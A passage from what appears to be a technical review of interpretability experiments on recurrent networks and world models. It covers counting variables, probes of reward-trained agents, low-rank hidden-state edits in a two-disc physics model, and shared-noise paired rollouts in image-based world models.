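The most direct test of a variable shared across steps uses a counting task. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained GRUs and LSTMs (a related design with an additional memory vector) on sequences of 1 to 20 demonstration tokens followed by a trigger token. The network then had to produce the same number of response tokens and stop. In one version, there were three kinds of demonstration token, and the response token differed from all of them.

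The proposed explanation has two variables. One counts up during the demonstration and down during the response, and the other records which phase the network is in. Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search with a single rotation for all steps, and took the source and the target from independently chosen steps of different sequences. Suppose the target network has received six demonstration tokens and given two responses, so its count is 4, and the source's count is 2. If the source's count replaces the target's, the network should give two more responses and stop. They scored a trial as correct only if every later response and the stop were right.

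In this version of the task, the up-and-down account matched the networks well, and better than an alternative with separate counters for demonstrations and responses. The same count variable therefore worked at many steps and in both phases. It was less reliable for swaps between very different counts and for large counts, and therefore also late in long demonstrations, where the count equals the number of tokens so far. Swapping individual units without the rotation worked less well. In a 20-unit LSTM, two units followed the count closely, but swapping them produced the right behaviour only 40 per cent of the time.

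The swaps excluded the trigger token, where the variable behaves differently. Grant and colleagues plotted the count direction of a small LSTM and found that the reading rises by one more at the trigger, although no demonstration token has arrived. It then drops by two at the first response, which brings it to the correct value. A simple account of the count would be wrong at the trigger but correct immediately before and after it.

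A small change to the task, using the same tokens for the demonstration and the response, made the explanation much harder to identify. Rotations then gave poor results in the GRUs for both the up-and-down account and the account with two counters. When Grant and colleagues allowed general invertible linear maps, which can stretch the hidden state as well as rotate it, accuracy rose above 95 per cent for both. One reason may be that the difference between the two counters equals the single count in the up-and-down account. But neither account matched a plot of the main directions of the GRU's activity. During the response, the state moved along a line in the same direction as during the demonstration, at a speed that depended on the total. Even a linear map shared across steps can be flexible enough to support two rival explanations. It did not support every explanation, since another program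 reached only 72 per cent on the first version of the task and 89 per cent on the second.

### Hidden automata

In the counting task, the networks had to track the count to answer correctly, but an agent trained on reward may not learn the variables its designers have in mind. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested this with finite automata, machines that move between a few states according to fixed rules as they receive symbols. At each step, the agent and the environment were equally likely to choose the next symbol. The agent saw every symbol but not the automaton's state, and received a reward only if the automaton finished in an accepting state.

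A GRU trained directly to report the state did so perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. Agents trained on reward often did not learn the state. These failures were most common for permutation automata, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same one. An example is a machine that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, which depends on every symbol. A linear probe failed to recover the state adequately from the agent's network for 86 of 103 permutation automata and 20 of 50 other automata. A non-linear probe also failed in 103 of these 106 cases, so the limits of linear maps don't explain those failures.

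The correct rules of the environment were known in every case, but for most of the permutation automata they would have explained the agent poorly. World models are in a better position because they learn to predict observations. When Allchin added an observation that revealed the state 10 per cent of the time, and trained the agent to predict it, the probe's advantage over guessing the most common state rose from 14 to 47 percentage points on a five-state task. Most of this gain came from the observation itself, since adding it without the prediction training gave an advantage of 38 points.

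To test whether the agents used the state, Allchin edited the network's activity along the direction the probe had found and checked whether the agent switched to the action appropriate to the new state. Seven agents with additional training to predict the state switched in 32 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for random edits of the same size. Five agents trained on reward alone, on a task where the probe could read the state well, switched in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, and two of the five did no better than with random edits.

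For each agent, Allchin fitted one linear probe to states from whole episodes of 16, 32 and 64 steps. Where the probe succeeded, the same linear reading therefore worked well enough on average across the episode. But the scores pool all the steps, so the probe could have failed at particular steps without this being visible in the scores. The edits also tested only the agent's immediate choice of action.

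## A single edit to a small recurrent world model

The edits to Allchin's agents tested only the effect on the next action. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) changed the hidden state of a small world model once, let the model run undisturbed for 12 more steps, and compared its predictions with the future that the change should have produced. The physics is simple enough to calculate that future exactly, which makes this the closest controlled test of what a variable does over a whole rollout.

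### Two discs and two histories

The environment contains two discs of radius 0.25 that move in a square box, bounce off its walls and collide with each other. Its full state consists of eight numbers, two position coordinates and two velocity components for each disc. The world model receives these numbers, with a little noise, at steps 0 to 4 and again at step 7, but receives nothing about the discs at steps 5 and 6. After step 7 it runs for 12 steps without observations.

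The model's hidden state has 192 numbers. Each of the two discs has a recurrent block of 48 and a smaller block of 16, and the remaining 64 form a shared block. The update involves no sampling, so two runs from the same state never differ by chance. An observation at first changes only the two small blocks, then affects the other 160 numbers one step later.

Each test case is a pair of histories that are identical up to step 7, including the noise in the observations. At step 7, one velocity component of one disc differs by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264, in either direction. The fastest discs move at about 0.67. A step lasts 0.25 time units, so without a collision the largest change moves a disc 0.79 units (about one and a half diameters) off its original path by the end of the rollout, and the smallest moves it 0.2 units.

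If the network receives the changed observation as ordinary input, it computes its own counterfactual hidden state. The two hidden states at step 7 can differ in at most 16 numbers, because each disc's observation enters only that disc's block.

### Building the edit

For each network, Liu and Chen took 1,024 such pairs, subtracted the original hidden state from the counterfactual one, and stacked the differences as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition finds the direction that accounts for the most of the rows' total squared length, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most of the remainder, and so on. The first $r$ directions form the columns of a matrix $U_r$. An individual direction need not correspond to a physical quantity, because rotating the directions within the subspace they span would allow exactly the same edits.

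The second ingredient is a rule for how far to move along each direction. Liu and Chen fitted a linear map with an intercept that takes 12 numbers, namely the requested change in each of the four velocity components and the eight true positions and velocities at step 7. It returns $r$ coordinates, $c$, and the edit is

$$h_7^* = h_7 + U_r\,c$$

This edit requires only the present situation and a request, whereas an interchange intervention requires a second run. The map never receives the counterfactual hidden state of the case being tested.

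### Scoring a rollout

A failed edit is hard to interpret if the network couldn't have predicted the requested future without the edit. Liu and Chen therefore first gave each network the changed observation and let it run. In three newly trained networks, at least 92 per cent of cases passed in every group, so world-model error was small enough to run the main test.

They scored each edited rollout against the simulator on five measures:

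- the error in the edited velocity at step 7;
- the error in quantities derived from the state at step 7, such as the distance between the discs;
- the error over the 12 predicted steps;
- the largest error at step 7 in any number that should not have changed;
- violations of the physics, such as overlapping discs.

The first four express errors relative to each quantity's typical spread. A case passes only if it stays within the limits on all five.

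In one group of cases, nothing collides during the rollout. In the other, the original future contains a collision and the edit changes what follows. To pass, a network had to succeed in at least 80 per cent of the cases in each group and pass checks on the median errors and the controls. The procedure succeeded if two of three networks passed.

### Four directions

Liu and Chen tried edits with 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32 directions on three development networks. Four was the smallest number that passed. The result was the same when they replaced the fitted map with the best possible coordinates, computed from the true hidden-state difference.

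The four directions match the number of velocity components that a request can change. If the network responded to each component along its own fixed direction, four directions would be exactly enough and two would be too few. The tests did not include three directions. The compression is also smaller than "from 192 to 4" suggests, because the differences at step 7 lie entirely within the two small blocks, which contain 32 numbers.

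Liu and Chen repeated the procedure on three new networks without changing the number of directions or any other setting. The table shows the percentage of cases that passed.

| | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| First new network | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Second new network | 100.0 | 92.2 |
| Third new network | 71.1 | 97.3 |

Two of the three networks passed in full. The third missed the 80 per cent requirement in the group without collisions, which one would expect to be easier. A random edit of the same size failed in all three. Edits aimed at the wrong disc or made at the wrong time also failed to reproduce the effect.

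### Other steps and joint changes

Liu and Chen then applied the directions and map they had fitted at step 7, unchanged, to steps 5, 6, 8 and 9. At each of these steps, two of the three new networks again passed. Fitting a separate edit for each step gave the same count. This is evidence that the steps share a map, at least for writing a velocity into the hidden state.

The network had just received an observation each time it was edited. The steps differ in how many frames were missing before that observation, from none at step 5 to four at step 9. They don't correspond to different points within a free-running rollout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same edit would work on the fifth imagined step.

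Edits fitted on changes to one velocity component also worked for changes to both components of the same disc's velocity. Liu and Chen compared three ways of making 101 such joint changes in each network: giving the network the changed observation, projecting the true hidden-state difference onto the four directions, and using the fitted map. In networks trained on single changes but not joint ones, the median pass rates were 97, 94 and 90 per cent, respectively. In networks also trained on joint changes, they were 99, 100 and 98 per cent. An edit of the same strength with the wrong mix of horizontal and vertical change did not have the intended effect.

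Because the map is linear apart from its intercept, the joint edit is the sum of the horizontal and vertical edits, with the part that doesn't depend on the request counted once. The network's own response to a joint change is not such a sum. Liu and Chen rescaled the hidden state so that all its directions varied equally in ordinary runs, then compared the response to a joint change with the sum of the responses to the two single changes. The two differed by 62 per cent of their average length in the first set of networks and 50 per cent in the second.

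So adding two edits can put the network in a state it would not have reached by itself and still produce the right predicted future. Distance to the "correct" hidden state was also a poor guide to how well the edits worked across networks, since they worked better in the second set than in the first despite being further from the projected true difference. A successful rollout is therefore evidence that the edited and counterfactual states have similar consequences, but not that they are nearly the same state.

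### An entry point to the dynamics

If four coordinates are enough to install a new velocity, it is tempting to treat them as the high-level variable and look for a rule that updates them. Liu and Chen tested whether the effect of an edit stays where the edit put it. They fitted a linear approximation, $K$, to one step of the network in the rescaled coordinates. With $P$ for the projection onto the four directions, the share of the one-step response that stays inside them is

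$$R = \frac{\|PKP\|^2}{\|KP\|^2}$$

A velocity change enters the network along four directions. One step later, those directions held 1.6 per cent of the response in the networks trained on single changes and 2.7 to 2.8 per cent in those trained on joint changes as well. Both results are close to the 2.1 per cent that any four directions would hold if the response were spread evenly over all 192.

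Leakage is not quite the same thing as a failure of closure, which requires the next values of a variable to depend only on its present values and the action. Consider two small systems:

$$\text{(a)}\quad u' = 0.1u,\quad w' = u + 0.5w \qquad\qquad \text{(b)}\quad u' = u + w,\quad w' = 0.5w$$

In (a), $u$ is closed because its next value depends only on $u$, even though about 99 per cent of the squared effect of an edit to $u$ is in $w$ after one step. In (b), an edit to $u$ stays entirely in $u$, but $u$ is not closed because its next value also depends on $w$. A direct test of closure would have to compare states that have the same values in the four coordinates and differ elsewhere.

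However, closure alone would not make the four coordinates a useful high-level state. In (a), if the prediction depends on $w$, knowing $u$ after the first step isn't enough to forecast it. Liu and Chen's network has the same problem. At step 8 the changed velocity can still affect 11 predicted steps, but most of its effect on the hidden state is outside the four directions. The small part that remains in those directions could still be readable if the other activity there is small, so the percentages alone don't show how well one could read the velocity from them.

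The network's wiring makes some leakage unsurprising. During free running, each step recomputes the two small blocks from the other 160 numbers in the state, so an edit to the blocks persists only if it first changes those other numbers. DreamerV3 trains its prior to match its posterior, which encourages the network to write similar content back into $z$. Liu and Chen's training losses include no such term.

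One of their scoring checks comes close to testing a better candidate for a closed state, the eight physical variables. It decodes these variables at one step, advances them with the simulator, and compares the result with the values decoded at the next step. This is the one-step condition, with the decoder as $\tau$ and the true physics as $G$. But the check shares a limit with several others, and without collisions that limit is 20 times the typical spread of the quantities, so positions could be off by more than the width of the box and still pass. A tighter limit could show whether the network's predictions follow a closed rule in the eight variables, wherever in the hidden state it keeps them.

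### Where the edit goes next

A follow-up, *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), traced the difference between an edited run and the matching unedited run. In three networks, only 0.8 to 13.7 per cent of the difference's squared length lay in the original four directions after one step. Chen and Liu then calculated where those directions should have moved by multiplying them by the Jacobian of each update along the unedited run. The Jacobian is the update's derivative, a 192-by-192 matrix that shows how a small change in the state alters the next state. The moved directions contained 87 to 97 per cent of the difference after one step and 88 to 98 per cent after twelve.

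The rotating pair of units in the theory section also had to be read differently at each step, but Chen and Liu's directions change less regularly because they depend on the state as well as the step. Finding the direction to read at step 12 requires running the full network and differentiating it along the way. The result describes how the edit propagates, but falls well short of a high-level model that predicts the future by itself.

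For any sufficiently small edit, nearly all of the later difference lies in the moved directions, whichever four one starts with, provided the effect doesn't die out. The high percentages therefore show that these velocity edits are small enough, or the network smooth enough, for the linear approximation to work at full size. They provide little evidence about whether the network organises velocity compactly.

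In a second experiment, Chen and Liu tested whether the difference that the Jacobians predicted at a later step would work like the original edit. They added it to the unedited state at that step and let the network continue running. They then scored how much of the original edit's benefit remained, where 0 meant no improvement over the unedited run and 1 meant as much as the original edit gave. Across nine networks, the median scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.03, and all but one of the 18 results exceeded 0.85.

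The approximation was much less accurate when used to predict the outputs directly. Over the next eight steps, the error of a linear prediction from the unedited state was 19 to 42 per cent of the size of the edit's effect without collisions, and 62 to 116 per cent with them. This approximation therefore fails when there are collisions, as does a single expansion factor.

Chen and Liu state that their experiments neither establish nor rule out a closed, reduced state. Such a state might be nonlinear or need more than four numbers. The physics itself needs eight, because one disc's future depends on where the other is.

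### Position edits and the value of controls

Liu and Chen also tried to edit position. They shifted one coordinate of one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, left the velocities unchanged, and built the edit in the same way. At every size, the edited rollouts passed the raw test in all three development networks, but so did rollouts with no edit and rollouts with a random edit of equal size. The edit failed the check that it was specific to the intended disc in all three networks.

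If the position test used the same limits as the velocity test, those limits explain most of this result. A shift of 0.20 is at most 0.36 of the typical spread in position, which is below the limit of 0.39 on the edited quantity in the group without collisions. Over the 12 predicted steps, a constant offset of that size produces an error of about 0.13, below the limit of 0.29. A network that ignored the requested shift but was otherwise accurate would therefore pass every time.

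The same arithmetic applies to part of the velocity test. The middle-sized change, 0.132, is 0.33 to 0.37 of the typical spread in velocity, and if a network ignores it and nothing collides, the error over the rollout is about 0.2. Both figures are within the limit. Only the largest change is too big for a network to ignore and still pass. If the three sizes are equally common, a network that ignored every request could pass about 67 per cent of the cases without collisions. The third new network passed 71 per cent of them.

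This doesn't overturn the velocity result. The unedited and random controls failed there, as they should, and the other two networks scored well above 67 per cent. But the pass rates overstate how much the edit contributed. A more informative measure would be how much closer each edited rollout came to the target than the unedited one did, which Liu and Chen report for joint changes.

Chen and Liu's follow-up is stricter in this respect. They measured distance to the network's own counterfactual future, which removes world-model error from the comparison, and required the edit to improve on the unedited run in at least three-quarters of cases. When they restarted the network from the predicted differences, the correct edit also had to beat three alternatives: the edit with its sign reversed, an edit to the other disc, and a different edit within the same four directions. The last is a much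 harder control than a random direction among 192, because it tests whether the coordinates matter once the subspace is right. Seven of the ten networks passed every test. One of the other three had failed the preliminary check on its ordinary predictions.

The failed position edit also doesn't show that the network lacks information about position, since larger shifts or tighter limits might have revealed a working edit. The experiment does show that an edited rollout can be accurate even when the edit contributed nothing, and that only comparison with the unedited run reveals this.

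### Limits of the experiment

The original experiment used one architecture. Chen and Liu later found similar behaviour in an LSTM with a 384-number state. The moved directions again contained most of the difference, and the restarts worked. The LSTM edit needed six directions, since one, two and four had failed in development. It was a projection of the true counterfactual difference, so it doesn't show that anyone could construct the edit from a request alone.

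The success of the four-direction edit may depend on how the networks were trained. Half of the histories in each training batch contained a sudden velocity change at one of steps 5 to 9, the same steps at which Liu and Chen later made their edits, so the networks had been trained to continue from altered velocities. Liu and Chen also trained networks on unaltered histories only, and these handled joint changes fairly well when given the changed observation, with a median pass rate of 88 per cent. However, they did not include the four-direction edit in this comparison.

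All actions were zero, so the results describe the network's predictions and not the behaviour of an agent. An agent's responses could amplify or cancel the edit. The physics was deterministic and involved only two discs, so there was no need to separate the edit's effect from chance.

Finally, the observations were numbers that included velocities, and the map that built the edit used the simulator's true state. A model that learns from video has to infer velocity from successive frames, and *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same editing method had little lasting benefit in image-based world models.

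## Paired rollouts in image-based world models

Some experiments on image-based world models changed the network at one step and checked only the prediction for that step.

### Same-step edits

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studied two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 discrete tokens and uses a transformer to predict the tokens of the next frame. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, starting from noise and removing it in several passes through a network.

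In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. Small non-linear probes raised both figures to 0.91. Probes recovered the vertical position less accurately, at 0.58 and 0.57. In Pong, the best linear figures for the ball were 0.97 and 0.98. Probes also recovered the paddle's position in Breakout almost perfectly, but a probe on the raw pixels did too, so the paddle result is weak evidence about what the models had learned. The pixel probe failed completely for the ball.

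Zhang then shifted the hidden states of IRIS along each probe's direction and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the predicted distribution over the next tokens changed. The size of the shift and the size of the change had a correlation of at least 0.96 for every variable. Almost any direction that affects the prediction could give a correlation this high, because for small edits in any direction the divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's size, and evenly spaced numbers starting at zero have a correlation of about 0.96 or 0.97 with their own squares. Zhang reports no random directions for comparison. The correlation also doesn't show that the predicted ball moved to the intended place.

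In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) used a stricter test. They trained a transformer on one-dimensional images of two moving discs, edited its hidden state to move one disc, and compared the next predicted image with the one a simulator produced after the same change. Probes read the discs' positions well, but edits along the probes' directions failed, so being able to read a variable easily was a bad guide to how to set it. A map trained to go directly from the simulator's state to the hidden state worked, although it predicted the hidden state poorly.

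Both studies measure an edit's effect only on the next prediction. In a rollout, that prediction becomes an input, and an edit may be too weak to change it. IRIS feeds its sampled tokens back in as input. The largest divergence Zhang reports for a ball edit is about 0.002, so the token distributions with and without the edit differ in at most about 3 per cent of their probability. With well-matched random draws, at least about 97 per cent of the sampled tokens would be the same in both cases. If an edit changes the output, its effect may still fade, grow or turn harmful over the next few steps.

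Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) used feedback to steer the activity of three robot-control models, and made two of them more robust to changes in the camera, the gripper and visual noise (*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*). Because this method corrects the activity repeatedly, it doesn't show whether a single edit lasts, and holding a variable fixed has the same limitation.

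### Giving both rollouts the same noise

Two rollouts of a model that samples can differ by chance, so an experimenter measuring how long an edit lasts has to give the edited and unedited rollouts the same random draws. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) describes how to do this. The two rollouts are identical up to the intervention and use the same draws at each time step after it, so any difference between them comes from the intervention. Because the model generated the first rollout, the experimenter can store its draws and doesn't have to infer the noise. The paper illustrates the method only in a small grid world. With shared noise, almost nothing changed outside the area that the intervention could affect, while fresh noise produced chance differences throughout that outside area.

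Suppose that 50 per cent of unedited rollouts and 60 per cent of edited ones end in a crash. Each pair shares one random number between 0 and 1, and the unedited run crashes if the number is below 0.5, the edited run if it is below 0.6. The outcomes then differ in 10 per cent of pairs, always because the edit added a crash. If each run has its own random number, the outcomes differ in 50 per cent of pairs, and in 20 per cent the edit appears to have prevented a crash. The average effect is 10 percentage points with both methods, but separate draws require about five times as many pairs to estimate it equally well.

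With more than two outcomes, "the same noise" can mean several things. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of four codes, A to D, from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. One sampling method lays the probabilities end to end in that order and draws a point on the line. A draw of 0.45 selects B before the edit and C after it, even though the edit halved C's probability and left B's unchanged. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) gives a similar example and proposes a method that prevents such switches. It adds independent Gumbel noise to each code's log-probability and selects the code with the largest total. If both runs use the same noise, the selection can't switch from B to C, because C's log-probability has fallen and B's hasn't changed.

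Gumbel noise is still only one possible choice, because infinitely many joint distributions have the same two marginal distributions, as *TACC* (2026) points out. The choice affects claims about a particular rollout, such as "this crash would not have happened without the edit", but not the average difference between edited and unedited rollouts, which depends only on their marginal distributions.

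Shared noise can also reveal the side effects of an edit. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) reused Gumbel noise to compare sentences generated before and after common edits to the models. They found that an edit aimed at gender also changed unrelated continuations.

### Immediate and sustained gain

In *RolloutFaith*, Yao and colleagues used shared noise to measure how long the benefit of an edit lasts in three world models. DreamerV3 carries a deterministic state $h$ and sampled codes $z$. STORM also samples codes but keeps its memory in a transformer's cache of earlier steps. DIAMOND predicts each frame from the previous four and carries no hidden state between steps, so it is recurrent only in that its own frames become its inputs.

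Each of the three tasks had its own score from 0 to 100, and a point on one task isn't comparable with a point on another. Crafter is a survival game on a grid, and its score is the share of map tiles that the model predicts correctly, weighted by type. In Cartpole, a moving cart has to balance a pole, and the score is the overlap between the predicted and real outlines. CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels, and its score measures how accurately the model predicts open space and solid ground.

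Each test begins with real frames. The model predicts four frames by itself, receives one edit while producing the next, and then predicts eight more without further editing. A second rollout has the same starting frames, actions and noise but no edit. Let $q(h)$ be the score $h$ steps after the edit. The two measures are

$$\text{immediate gain} = q_{\text{edited}}(0) - q_{\text{unedited}}(0)$$

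$$\text{sustained gain} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{h=1}^{8}\big[q_{\text{edited}}(h) - q_{\text{unedited}}(h)\big]$$

The sustained gain leaves out frames that the scoring method can't handle. Yao and colleagues ran 229 such tests per model, each with three sets of random draws. They first averaged the results within each episode or level, so that one with two tests didn't count twice.

They had planned to include Breakout, one of Zhang's two games, but their detector found the ball in none of DreamerV3's predicted frames and only 5 per cent of STORM's. An edit to the ball's position can't be scored if the ball doesn't appear in the predicted frames.

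Both measures compare predictions with real frames, so they show whether an edit reduces world-model error but don't test a high-level account of the network. For instance, an edit could raise the score by sharpening the whole image without setting the intended variable.

### Patching from the real observation

Yao and colleagues first tried an edit that relies on real observations, which an ordinary editor wouldn't have. They ran the model on these observations, recorded its activity at a chosen site, and copied that activity into the rollout. This is an interchange intervention whose source is the run on real data. In DreamerV3 and STORM, it replaces the numbers that determine the probabilities of the sampled codes with those the encoder produces from the real frame. It leaves DreamerV3's $h$ and STORM's cache unchanged. In DIAMOND, it replaces activity near the network's output with what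 the network computes there from the four preceding real frames.

In one STORM rollout on CoinRun, the patch raised terrain accuracy from 72.2 to 96.4 per cent at the edited step. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0 per cent with the patch and 61.3 per cent without it. The benefit had shrunk from 24 points to 9, which testing only the edited frame would not have shown. Comparing the later 70.0 per cent with the original 72.2 per cent would have suggested that no benefit remained. Yao and colleagues chose this rollout because it showed a clear repair followed by a decline. Its immediate gain was about four times the average for STORM on CoinRun.

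The table gives the average gains in points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Patch, edited step | Patch, steps 1–8 | Patch, step 8 | Best of ten fitted editors, steps 1–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 (6.65 to 15.74) | 8.02 | 0.31 (0.04 to 0.61) |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 (7.19 to 10.71) | 12.71 | 0.32 (0.09 to 0.58) |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 (2.20 to 6.07) | 1.47 | 2.25 (0.78 to 3.76) |
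| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 (0.75 to 1.78) | 0.74 | 0.32 (−0.12 to 0.76) |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 (0.64 to 1.20) | 0.91 | 3.22 (2.81 to 3.63) |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 (0.76 to 1.77) | 1.18 | 0.38 (0.02 to 0.84) |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 (2.09 to 5.48) | 1.97 | 2.06 (1.07 to 3.12) |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 (8.01 to 9.80) | 8.09 | 0.66 (0.26 to 1.04) |
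| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 (2.24 to 4.61) | 2.65 | 0.44 (0.16 to 0.74) |

The patch improved later predictions in all nine combinations, so activity at these sites has effects that outlast the edited step. When Yao and colleagues lengthened the averaging period from one step to eight, the gain fell for all three models on Crafter and for DIAMOND and STORM on CoinRun. It rose for DreamerV3 on CoinRun and for all three models on Cartpole, although only slightly for STORM. Whether the gain rose or fell seems to have depended more on the task than on the model.

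DIAMOND's gain on CoinRun averaged 4.14 points over eight steps but had fallen to 1.47 by step 8, with an interval from −0.83 to 3.76, so the average doesn't show the full decline. A rising gain is also ambiguous, because the unedited rollout may have got worse while the edited one stayed about as good.

DreamerV3's gains may be small because it had little room to improve, rather than because its sampled codes matter less. Without any edit, it predicted about 94 per cent of the terrain correctly on a separate set of CoinRun levels, so no edit could have gained more than about 6 points there. STORM predicted 91 per cent correctly and DIAMOND 82 per cent. On average, DIAMOND's predictions were worse than repeating the last real frame.

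Part of the sustained benefit may not depend on correct information about the present. For DreamerV3 on Crafter, Yao and colleagues also patched in activity from a frame eight steps old. The immediate gain fell from 2.71 to −0.48, as one would expect from outdated information, but the sustained gain was still 0.42, about a third of its usual value. Perhaps codes from any recent real frame help the model somewhat.

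### Editors that have to work out the change

The patch needs activity from a run on real observations, so it can't serve as an ordinary editing tool. Yao and colleagues therefore fitted ten editors that compute the edit from only the model's current activity, a description of what the real frame shows, or both. Some use the average correction from training, or directions from probes. Others, including an adaptation of Liu and Chen's method, learn to predict the correction from examples. One editor, LoReFT, learns a small subspace and a rule for moving within it.

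The results were mostly weak. Of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, 25 had an interval for the sustained gain entirely above zero, and 4 had one entirely below it. Nearly half of the 25 came from DreamerV3 on Cartpole and CoinRun. The adaptation of Liu and Chen's method gained 1.09 points for DreamerV3 on Cartpole (0.81 to 1.38) and less than 0.4 everywhere else. These results don't show how well such editors could do with more data, since each had only 15 to 36 training examples. The intervals also leave out the variation from retraining an editor.

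The patch beat the best fitted editor in eight of the nine combinations. Seven of these advantages remained clear after adjusting for the nine comparisons, which also included an eleventh editor. The exception was STORM on Crafter, where the adjusted interval for the patch's advantage ran from −0.18 to 3.59.

In the ninth combination, DreamerV3 on Cartpole, LoReFT gained 3.22 points and the patch gained 0.92, with an interval of 1.90 to 2.68 for the difference. LoReFT gained more than the patch with each of the three sets of random draws, and a random edit of the same size gained 0.24. One possible explanation is that the patch corrects only the sampled codes and leaves the errors already in $h$. The decoder uses both the codes and $h$, so training an editor to improve the picture can produce codes that compensate for a faulty $h$. Yao and colleagues don't identify the cause.

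This success is poor evidence that LoReFT controls a variable such as the angle of the pole. When Yao and colleagues gave the editor a description of the model's own predicted frame as its target, which amounts to requesting no change, the sustained gain was again 3.22. LoReFT seems to have learned a general correction that improves DreamerV3's Cartpole predictions even when no edit is requested.

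The results of an editor based on probe directions depended much more on the requested target. For DIAMOND on CoinRun, the editor gained 2.25 points with the real target and lost 1.11 with the no-change target. This is better evidence of control, although the edit may also change other things.

### Size, direction and transfer

An edit can fail because it is too small or because it is in the wrong direction. To separate these causes, Yao and colleagues rescaled the patch to the length of the fitted edit while keeping the patch's direction.

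For DIAMOND on Crafter, LoReFT had a sustained gain of 0.18 (−0.30 to 0.66). An edit in the patch's direction gained only 0.48 at the length of LoReFT's edit, but 10.76 at the patch's full length. Yao and colleagues conclude that size was LoReFT's main limitation. I think the evidence only half establishes this, because it shows that an edit that small could not have worked, but not that a larger LoReFT edit would have. The only test of a larger edit used a variant of LoReFT trained on later frames. At the patch's length, that variant lost 3.39 points, so its direction was wrong as well.

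STORM is a clearer case of LoReFT editing in the wrong direction. On Cartpole, LoReFT gained 0.59 points (0.01 to 1.17), while the patch, rescaled to the same length as LoReFT's edit, gained 10.02. On Crafter, LoReFT lost 1.07 points (0.09 to 2.26), while the rescaled patch gained 3.43. The original patch gained 8.90 on Cartpole, less than the rescaled one. This result and LoReFT's result for DreamerV3 show that the original patch doesn't set an upper limit on what an edit can achieve.

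Many editors also did worse on new episodes or levels. In 68 of the 90 combinations, the sustained gain was lower on the test data than on the validation data used to choose the editor's settings, and in 25 the editor went from helping to harming. For DIAMOND on Cartpole, the gain from an editor that moves through a network of recorded states fell from 3.83 points in validation to −2.94 in the test (interval −4.67 to −1.20). For DIAMOND on Crafter, the gain from an edit along probe directions fell from 4.63 to −1.06, though the test interval (−2.81 to 0.43) includes zero.

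Some decline was inevitable because Yao and colleagues generally chose the settings with the highest sustained gain in validation, on as few as 6 examples, so their validation gains were partly due to luck. Such luck can explain why a gain shrinks towards zero, but not a loss as clear as the 2.94 points.

The ranking of editors also depended on the conditions. The best editor over eight steps differed from the best at the first step in four of nine combinations. The best editor also differed between tests with more and less varied later actions in five combinations, and between sets of random draws in four. The patch's benefit was more consistent. It was positive for every set of draws and both groups of actions, though its size varied. For STORM on Crafter, the benefit was 2.24 points when the later actions varied little and 4.81 when they varied more.

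### Where the effect travels

If an edit still affects the rollout after 20 steps, some part of the model's state must have carried its effect. To find out which part, Yao and colleagues let the edited rollout run for one step, then replaced one component of its state with the value from the unedited rollout. They let the model continue and measured how much of the gain disappeared over steps 9 to 24. When they replaced every component, the rollout matched the unedited one exactly, as it should.

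For each model, the table shows the patch's average gain in points on Cartpole over those later steps.

| | No replacement | Replace the newest frame or codes | Replace the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 12.88 | −1.20 | 11.97 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| STORM | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

In DIAMOND, "memory" means the three oldest of the four frames the network receives. Replacing all three removed little of the benefit, even though one of them was produced during the edit, whereas replacing the newest frame removed all of it. The important changes were therefore already in the next frame by the first step after the edit.

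In DreamerV3, by contrast, the patch's effect entered through the sampled codes $z$, which feed into the next deterministic state $h$, and continued through $h$. Replacing $z$ one step after the patch removed only 0.14 points of the gain (0.02 to 0.28), while replacing $h$ removed 1.10 (0.66 to 1.54). This explains why a map that identifies a variable at the edited site may fail to identify it there one step later, as with the velocity edits that quickly left their original four directions.

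STORM used both routes. Replacing the codes removed 3.10 points (1.70 to 4.56), and replacing the cached history removed 2.80 (1.42 to 4.26).

STORM's two losses add up to 5.90, more than the 5.54 points there were to lose, so the losses aren't shares of the total. Replacing one component creates a hybrid state, part from the edited run and part from the unedited one, that the model might never reach on its own. This mismatch can itself add to the loss, which may be why DIAMOND did worse than the unedited rollout after losing only its newest frame.

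To estimate this damage, Yao and colleagues repeated the replacement after random edits of the same size, for DreamerV3 on Cartpole and STORM on Cartpole and Crafter. In 5 of 12 comparisons, the loss was clearly larger after the real edit than after the random one. DreamerV3's $h$ showed a clear difference of 0.96 points for the patch (0.41 to 1.49), and both of STORM's components showed clear differences on Cartpole. None of STORM's comparisons on Crafter did. The control may miss some of the damage, because a random edit that barely affects the next state creates only a slight mismatch. DIAMOND had no such control, but the difference between its two replacements is so large that mismatch alone is unlikely to explain it.

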